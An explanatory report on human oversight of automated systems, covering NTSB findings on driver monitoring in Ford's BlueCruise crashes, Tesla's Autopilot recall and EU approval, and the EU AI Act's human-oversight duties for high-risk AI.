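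In 2021, the FDA and British and Canadian regulators published principles for machine learning, which said developers should focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses usability testing as a way to show that users can find and understand the information they need. Together, these documents give manufacturers reason to include user tests in their change plans. For instance, a manufacturer could commit to repeating the planted-error test whenever an update changes the program's error rate or the kinds of cases it gets wrong.

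Small tests are a poor way to compare versions of a device, though. To detect that the share of users who miss an error has risen from 5% to 10%, a manufacturer would need about 435 users on each version, at the usual significance level and power. Few could run a test that large for a monthly update. A test with fifteen users could still reveal a serious new source of confusion, but gradual changes will show up only in records of how people use the device.

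Outside medicine, there may be no test with users. Kahn and colleagues note that drivers sometimes receive new driver-assistance functions in an over-the-air update, with written notes but no training or exam.

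## Keeping drivers attentive in partly automated cars

Partial driving automation (SAE Level 2) is safe only if the driver keeps watching the road and steps in whenever the system fails. Drivers usually do this without training or a test. Carmakers therefore add driver monitoring, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and to respond if they are not.

Some systems only measure force on the steering wheel, which is a poor guide to attention, and they may allow long periods without any force. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in which Autopilot had steered for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. Newer systems use a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking.

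### Watching the road and taking over on request

At Level 2, the driver has to notice problems unaided, because the system may not detect them. At Level 3, the driver may look away, and the system must issue a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control within a set time.

An attention alert and a takeover request can seem alike, since both may consist of a chime and a flashing symbol. The driver only has to look up after an attention alert, because the car keeps driving, but has to start driving after a takeover request. A car that offers both levels of automation on the same journey can therefore cause mode confusion.

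The main difficulty at Level 2 is staying alert, because the driver has little to do for long periods but must be ready to act within a second or two. At Level 3 the driver no longer has to watch the road, but after twenty minutes of reading, a driver who receives a takeover request must work out the car's speed, the surrounding traffic and the reason for the request. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 72 mph (116 km/h), a car covers about 320 metres in ten seconds. A Level 3 system must either detect trouble that far ahead or handle it until the driver is ready, and it needs a safe way to stop if the driver never responds.

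Monitoring should confirm that the driver is watching the road at Level 2, but at Level 3 it only needs to confirm that the driver is awake, in the seat and able to respond.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise is Ford's partial automation system. In its hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. The NTSB investigated two crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away.

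| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of two stationary cars |
| Distance at which the stationary car was visible | About 1,300 feet (400 metres) | At least 524 feet (160 metres) |
| Last attention alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
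| Camera system's assessment in the last 5 seconds | Attentive | Attentive |
| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Phone |

The San Antonio driver had bought his Ford new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and knew how BlueCruise worked. He was following directions to a charging station when he approached a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a straight, lit motorway. He told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all," although another driver had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

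In Philadelphia, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A third car swerved around them shortly before the Ford arrived. That car may have hidden the stopped cars from the Ford driver, but the recorded data did not go back far enough for the NTSB to confirm this. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to begin avoiding the crash.

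Ford's camera system waited until a driver had looked away continuously for five seconds before giving its first alert. A car at 72 mph travels 32.2 metres a second, so in five seconds it covers

5 × 32.2 = 161 metres

That is almost exactly the distance at which the Elantra came into view. A driver who looked down at that moment could have hit it before the first alert sounded. At the 45 mph speed limit, the Elantra would have been in view for nearly eight seconds.

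### What the monitoring camera registered

The camera sat on the steering column. Its software assigned the driver's gaze to zones such as the windscreen, the instruments and the centre screen, and counted the driver as attentive only when the gaze was on the windscreen. If the driver ignored the first alert, the warnings escalated to continuous sound and vibration, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or stopped. But a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the five-second timer.

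In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver alternated between looking at the navigation screen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds), so he watched the road for one second in total. Each glance at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car electronics. Each glance at the road restarted the timer in the driver-monitoring software, which rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

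The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. One camera image showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later put a man of similar height in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone in that position. The system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen, because the camera could not see what was between the wheel and the windscreen. The investigators never examined the driver's phone, and her records showed no call or text at the moment of the crash, so they inferred from the image and her failure to react that she was using it.

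Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a stricter standard for its top ratings. The system must alert drivers who look away from the road for three seconds. It must also detect when short glances away add up to ten seconds within half a minute, and the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must recognise a phone held near the top of the wheel as well.

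A system that added up glances would have responded differently to the San Antonio driver. The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute. But he received two alerts in that time, the second when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. He must have looked up, because the warnings did not escalate, and then gone back to the screen. He might have responded to another chime the same way. Adding up glances would help more if the car then did something the driver could not dismiss so easily, such as slowing down or switching off the hands-free mode for the rest of the trip.

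### What drivers can take in at a glance

Laboratory studies explain why the San Antonio driver's glances were too short. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2019), people needed less than half a second of video to reliably detect sudden, obvious road hazards, but hazards appeared in half of the clips. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, people who were shown the road only briefly missed 57% of them. A stopped car on a quiet motorway is even rarer, so drivers probably need a longer look to recognise it.

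Looking away from the road also slows drivers' responses after they look back. In a driving simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just as drivers looked back at the road. Drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond after glancing inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds, and had no collisions, but they took 2 seconds and collided more often after glances longer than 1.6 seconds. They were steering the car themselves, so the experiment does not measure any further delay that automation might cause.

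Drivers can look straight at a danger and still fail to act, and a camera that measured their gaze perfectly would rate them attentive. Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

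### Speeding, braking and alcohol

The Philadelphia driver was travelling about 27 mph over the limit, and BlueCruise maintained that speed. The car could adjust its cruising speed to the posted limit, but this feature was optional, and drivers could set it up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off, because it would have held the car to 65 mph. Even that speed was far too fast for the work zone. Hands-free mode allowed speeds up to 80 mph, and the version that required hands on the wheel allowed up to 113 mph.

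Above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford told investigators that it chose this design because sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars at long range, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. This concern is reasonable, but the owner's manual did not mention the limitation. A driver could therefore set the cruise control to 75 mph without knowing that the car would not slow for a stopped vehicle.

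Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking, a separate system, and keep using BlueCruise, which the NTSB considered a design flaw. Both drivers had left it on, so this flaw did not cause either crash. In Philadelphia, the sensors identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second. Ford said it would not expect the current generation of such systems to brake for a stationary car in these conditions.

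A federal standard issued in 2024 will require better braking on most new cars from September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and must at least begin braking at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car that brakes early enough to stop from 62 mph would slow from 74 mph to about 39 mph before impact. In the crash data it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower one. The standard would have made the San Antonio crash far more survivable even if the driver had done nothing differently.

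In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the stationary Honda probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment. This may explain why he had stopped in the lane. Police found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford driver had an estimated level of 0.14 to 0.19, above the standard of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired the driver further.

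Ford's camera was not designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness. Another feature in the car monitored the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, but it did not work when BlueCruise was steering. The crashes do not show how much automation contributed to the Philadelphia driver's failure to brake, since someone that drunk might also have crashed in an ordinary car.

### What the NTSB recommended

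The NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars that counts repeated short glances away from the road, detects whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, and alerts drivers soon enough to keep their glances away short. It asked Ford to make the same improvements, and to keep emergency braking on and limit speeding whenever BlueCruise is in use. It wanted the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what their sensors can handle. It also repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and limit or prevent driving.

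The NTSB investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act. Its recommendations to Ford also cover only new vehicles, so they would not help people who already own a Mach-E.

The NTSB also recommends that new Level 2 cars notify the manufacturer of serious crashes and record what the automation was doing. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Its cars did not automatically report airbag deployments.

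### Tesla's recall and repair by software alert

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to better ensure that drivers paid attention when using Autopilot, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The recall was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on drivers, including suspending drivers from Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive.

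NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair in April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received it. The agency was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the repair and could easily reverse it. An owner who likes using a phone while the car steers has little reason to opt in to stricter supervision.

Crashes after an update do not prove that it failed, since it might have prevented others. A good test would compare crashes per mile with Autopilot in use before and after the update, on similar roads. It would also measure how long drivers looked away, because serious crashes are too rare to reveal a modest change quickly. Counting alerts would not be enough, because fewer alerts could mean either that drivers were watching the road or that they had learned to touch the wheel just often enough to avoid them.

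Alerts can become routine. In a recent study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers using a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph.

Such behaviour is foreseeable misuse, which means use outside the instructions that the maker could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. A warning in the manual is a weak safeguard against such a widespread belief, particularly when everyday driving seems to confirm it.

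In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act on misuse of Autopilot and of Tesla's more capable Full Self-Driving system, which also requires an attentive driver. He cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year, and asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with sunglasses, hats or a blocked camera. The videos don't show how often drivers fall asleep, but they suggest that drivers were still getting past the safeguards well after the recall.

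NHTSA also has two investigations into Full Self-Driving itself. It opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. According to Claims Journal, it escalated the other in March 2026, covering 3.2 million cars, over concerns that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. Both concern the system's behaviour, but Tesla also expects the driver to catch the mistakes they identify.

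*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in October 2025. In each case, another vehicle hit a Tesla from behind after it had stopped in a live motorway lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted its accounts of both crashes, so the public cannot tell why the cars stopped. The crashes still show a problem with the usual last step of driver monitoring, which is to stop the car if the driver does not respond. A car that stops in its lane becomes the kind of obstacle that the two Fords failed to detect.

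### Approval before sale in Europe

American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal standards, and no federal standard covers driver monitoring at Level 2. NHTSA can investigate a system already on the road and seek a recall if it finds a defect. In Europe, a national authority must check each type of car against common rules and approve it before the manufacturer can sell it.

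UN Regulation 171 is the main international rule for Level 2 systems, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". It leaves the driver responsible for driving and requires the system to check that the driver stays engaged, using signs such as hands on the wheel and gaze direction. If the driver disengages, the system must give increasingly urgent warnings and, if these fail, bring the car to a safe stop. The manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse, avoid misleading descriptions of what the system can do, and report on how safely the system performs in use.

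Since July 2026, EU law has separately required all new cars to have a distraction warning that works whether or not the automation is on. The requirement covers drivers who use a phone while steering by hand, whom a Level 2 rule would not cover.

The Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that nearly a dozen countries have followed, and that Italy is the most populous to begin a rollout. EU-wide approval needs support from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population.

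Many had expected that vote in October, but it did not take place. The committee set aside only 25 minutes for the subject on 6 October (Loupia, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*, 2026). The EU then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. Germany's transport minister supports fast approval (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*, 2026), and France plans to vote in favour (Reuters, *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level*, 2026). But the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety changes (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

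Tesla has also changed the system's name to "Tesla Assisted Driving", as ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) notes. The old name, "Full Self-Driving", encouraged the misunderstanding that the rules try to prevent, so the new one should help a little. It will probably help less with owners who have already made up their minds about what the car can do.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objects to the approval process as well as the system itself. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads on the basis of one national approval. Supervising a car is harder there than on the motorways to which Ford limits its hands-free mode, since a child, for example, can step off a pavement while the driver briefly glances away.

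Requiring approval before sale makes the manufacturer prove that its system is safe and can keep a bad design off the road. However, outsiders cannot judge the evidence if the authority keeps it secret. Popa reports that the Dutch regulator sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Tests before sale also involve relatively few drivers, who may still be cautious because the system is new to them, whereas overreliance tends to grow over months of trouble-free driving.

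Defect investigation, by contrast, can draw on billions of miles of ordinary use, but people are already exposed to the risk, and the regulator sees only what companies detect and report. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes with Level 2 systems, about 85% of the US total, while Ford submitted 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to Tesla's cars reporting crashes automatically. A regulator that judged companies by their number of reports would therefore penalise the company with the best reporting.

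The two approaches complement each other. Approval can require a sensible camera, speed limits and emergency braking from the start, and data from the road can show how drivers behave once they are used to the car.

### Whether to avoid shared control altogether

Some engineers conclude that no car should depend on a person to supervise it. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, let employees commute in a prototype that drove itself on motorways and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras in the car recorded them using phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. The company dropped the product and worked on cars that need no driver.

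A simple model shows why the middle ground can be dangerous. Let *m* be the share of hazards that end in a crash when a person drives with automatic emergency braking as a backup. Let *s* be the share that a partial automation system fails to handle, and *a* the share of those failures that the supervising driver also misses. Partial automation is safer only if

*s* · *a* < *m*

Suppose *m*, the crash rate in ordinary driving, is 10 in 10,000 hazards. A system that fails on 1% of hazards, with a driver who misses 8% of those failures, leads to 8 crashes in 10,000 hazards, which is slightly safer. Engineers then halve the system's failure rate to 0.5%. If drivers respond by relaxing and miss 25% of the failures, there are 12.5 crashes, so the car is more dangerous with the better system. If the failure rate fell below 0.1%, the car would be safer than an ordinary driver even with nobody watching.

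These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out hazards that the automation creates, such as braking for no reason. But drivers do relax as systems improve. In research by Reagan and colleagues (2025), drivers did more unrelated tasks with a manufacturer's later system, which steered continuously for longer, than with its earlier one.

Driverless cars have a good early record. Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, reported in 2025 that the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel. There were few serious crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The cars also drove mainly on streets in a few cities that Waymo had chosen and mapped. The result supports removing the driver where a company can do so safely, but it does not mean the technology is ready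 for every road where people now use Level 2.

The main reply is that partial automation prevents some crashes. It can keep a car in its lane when the driver nods off, and it keeps a safe distance when the driver's mind wanders. In the model, a tired or drunk driver has a high *m*, so even an unsupervised system might drive better than they would. But the same system could also lead such a person to drive when they would otherwise have taken a taxi.

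So far, crash data offer little support for this reply. An IIHS study by Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. But the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and the study did not isolate miles driven with the system on, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Emergency braking and collision warnings do reduce crashes, and they do not require the driver to supervise the car.

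Manufacturers can also keep shared control but give the driver more of the work. Some systems let the driver steer alongside the automation, and they hold the lane less precisely so that the driver feels a need to take part. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that this improves engagement, but only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel. It also makes the car less relaxing to use, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason not to offer it.

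Better data could show which of these designs is safest on which roads. In the EU, new cars must record the state of their safety systems for 30 seconds before a crash. US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a requirement.

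## Effective human oversight as a legal duty

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, imposes one duty of human oversight on many kinds of "high-risk" AI, whereas the rules on cockpits and partly automated cars each cover one kind of machine. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. The Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier.

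Suppose a city's benefits office uses a program that gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100. A case worker handles forty claims a day, seeing the score and reading the file before deciding whether to pay each one. This makes the case worker both operator and overseer. The Act requires such oversight to be "effective" but does not define the word.

### What makes oversight effective

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from its purpose. Oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so it is effective when the overseer is in a position to reduce risk reliably. They argue that this requires four things:

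- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack this, and so may someone whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
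- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests. A racist who oversees an admissions program and overrides its high rankings of applicants of colour has the other three but not this one.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues do not specify that threshold, so a regulator can use their definition to decide what to examine but not whether the oversight is sufficient.

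The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no meaningful choice in overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable than people who had a choice, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash.

The case worker has the power to pay any claim, but may still fail the other conditions. A bare score gives little insight into why the program flagged a claim. A manager who measures only speed gives the case worker a reason not to look further. Accountability can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they expect trouble justifying the change.

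Effective oversight requires much more than human presence. A person who approves whatever appears on the screen is formally in the loop but does not reduce risk. The same is true of a person with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

Oversight also differs from a right to appeal. The affected person has to start an appeal, which they can do only if they know about the decision and will do only if they think it worth contesting. By then the decision has usually done its harm. A job applicant may never find out that a program filtered out their CV. People also don't appeal against mistakes in their own favour, so the benefits office would learn from appeals about some of the claims it wrongly refused but none that it wrongly paid. An overseer can look for both kinds of error before the decision takes effect.

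### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 applies to the provider, the body that places the system on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Because this is a design duty, a warning in the manual is unlikely to satisfy it.

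Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. This applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data.

Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the benefits program, the provider might hide the score until the case worker has recorded a first opinion, and tell the office to limit the number of claims each case worker handles.

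Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable overseers to do. For each one, the table gives the conditions that Sterz and colleagues relate it to and an example from the benefits office.

| Overseers must be able to | Related condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Epistemic access | The case worker knows that the provider never tested the program on self-employed claimants |
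| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control | Staff see how often they have followed wrong scores |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access | Staff know whether a score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or a place in the top fifth |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power and self-control | The case worker can pay a high-scoring claim without a manager's approval |
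| (e) Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Causal power and self-control | Staff can switch off the scoring while payments continue |

The provider has to enable these only "as appropriate and proportionate", so some systems may not need all five. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection. It mixes concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as proper understanding, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. That omission could matter in the benefits office if the program uses last year's income. A case worker who does not know this cannot tell why the program treats someone who has just lost their job as suspicious.

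Article 14 barely addresses fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do and not what they want. The Act's fines give companies a reason to care about oversight, but an overworked case worker may not feel that pressure.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and they err independently, both will wrongly confirm

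0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%. Adding a second reviewer also means more correct matches are lost. If each reviewer rejects 5% of them, about 10% will not get both confirmations.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exemption may remove the check where people need it most, because a false match in those fields can lead to arrest or detention.

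Article 14 does not specify how to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but whether someone will press it in time also depends on the person and the workplace.

### What the deployer must do

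The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority, here the benefits office. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. A case worker who needs permission for every override lacks authority, and one with two minutes per claim arguably lacks support. A separate provision on AI literacy covers staff more widely.

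The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

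Other duties protect the people a system affects. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a system that is missing from the EU's database. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage in a targeted search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or similar authority. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

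Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures, which is sensible because a provider cannot know how many staff each office has. But while the provider supplies a system designed to be overseen and the deployer supplies capable staff, neither article expressly requires anyone to show that those staff can oversee that system in practice.

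The division of duties between providers and deployers suits automation bias especially badly. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the causes of this bias include the interface, which the provider controls, and fatigue, workload and training, which the deployer can influence. Yet only the provider's article names the bias. They argue for reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. This reading is plausible, but it is not explicit in the text.

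### New dates and an unfinished standard

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment published on 24 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Some other parts of the Act already apply, including transparency rules such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot.

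The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write the technical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. A court can still find that the provider's oversight measures were not effective.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, which covers quality management, on 19 October 2026. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards body, released it in August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

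The draft's DIN table of contents lists several subjects that Article 14 leaves out, including how quickly people must react, overload, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event, and lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. However, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing, describes the document as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A city office that buys a finished program may find less in it about how to organise its own staff.

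The standards bodies are also in a hurry. In an exceptional measure, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote after a positive consultation, with comments held over for the next version. A weakness raised in the consultation could therefore remain in the first edition. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to ensure more openness about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, providers can consult non-binding guides, such as the one from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA.

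### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

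Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by a machine alone, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee the machine. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the view that an organisation satisfies Article 22 simply by having an employee sign off each decision.

A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it explained the method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender would not know how the score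 was calculated.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a system could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still produce automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Staff in a benefits office, for example, may have full authority, a good interface and training on automation bias. But if they nearly always refuse claims that the system scores above 80 and pay the rest, the score might still count as the decision.

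A high rate of agreement could mean that case workers defer to the score, but careful case workers would also agree with an accurate program most of the time. To tell the difference, the office would have to look at what they do when the score is wrong.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The law permits more such decisions than before, provided that people can obtain information and human intervention and can contest the result, but it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. Like "effective" oversight, "meaningful" involvement probably requires more than a signature.

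### The argument for a duty

The case for requiring human oversight as a way of reducing risk rests on four premises:

1. AI systems make errors that their makers did not foresee.
2. A person can notice some of these errors.
3. That person can act in time to prevent harm.
4. The person's interventions do more good than harm.

If any of them fails for a particular use, oversight will not reduce the risk there.

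The first premise is hard to dispute, since no provider can test a benefits program on every combination of income, illness and family circumstances. But one can still object that a system that makes unforeseen errors needs more testing, and that adding an overseer may help its owner justify using it too soon. Supporters can reply that some errors will survive any amount of testing, and that Article 14 focuses on the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. This reply depends on regulators enforcing those requirements first.

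Critics have more evidence against the second premise. In the heart-sound experiment, few physicians noticed that their AI had stopped working. Sterz and colleagues also see an irony much like Bainbridge's in how organisations often buy AI to improve on human judgement and then appoint humans to supervise it.

But people do sometimes notice errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, cited by Sterz and colleagues, studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a program to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They did not depend on the score alone because they had other information about each family, including what the caller had told them. An overseer who sees only the system's output lacks this kind of information.

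The problem with the third premise is lack of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

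One answer to this objection is to choose which cases to check. Another is to slow the process down, which is easy for a benefit payment but impossible for a system that must act within milliseconds. If nobody can step in that quickly, people can still review the results afterwards and correct the system to prevent further harm, though this comes too late for anyone already harmed.

The fourth premise can fail even with a good overseer, because a person reviewing a very accurate system may introduce more errors than they correct, as the earlier calculation for reviewers showed. Overseers also have their own prejudices. Limiting when they intervene may help. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system proceeds on its own if the set has only one answer, and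 a person chooses if it has several. On some tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set.

Supporters can also argue that oversight has aims other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, finds three claims for oversight in the literature: it can correct error and bias, it makes a natural person accountable, and it brings empathy and attention to individual circumstances. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the AI Act's mention of automation bias alone may reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as power does not shift to machines.

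These aims are reasonable, but they support a different duty. If a city wants someone to listen to each claimant, the case worker needs time for that conversation, and a stop button will not help. An overseer who wrongly overrides the system can also deprive a claimant of money they are entitled to, so the city still has to count the errors its overseers introduce.

### Green's alternative

Whether the second, third and fourth premises hold depends on the system, the staff and the workload. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that governments should check whether they do before relying on oversight. The paper examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that staff have discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some call for "meaningful" human input.

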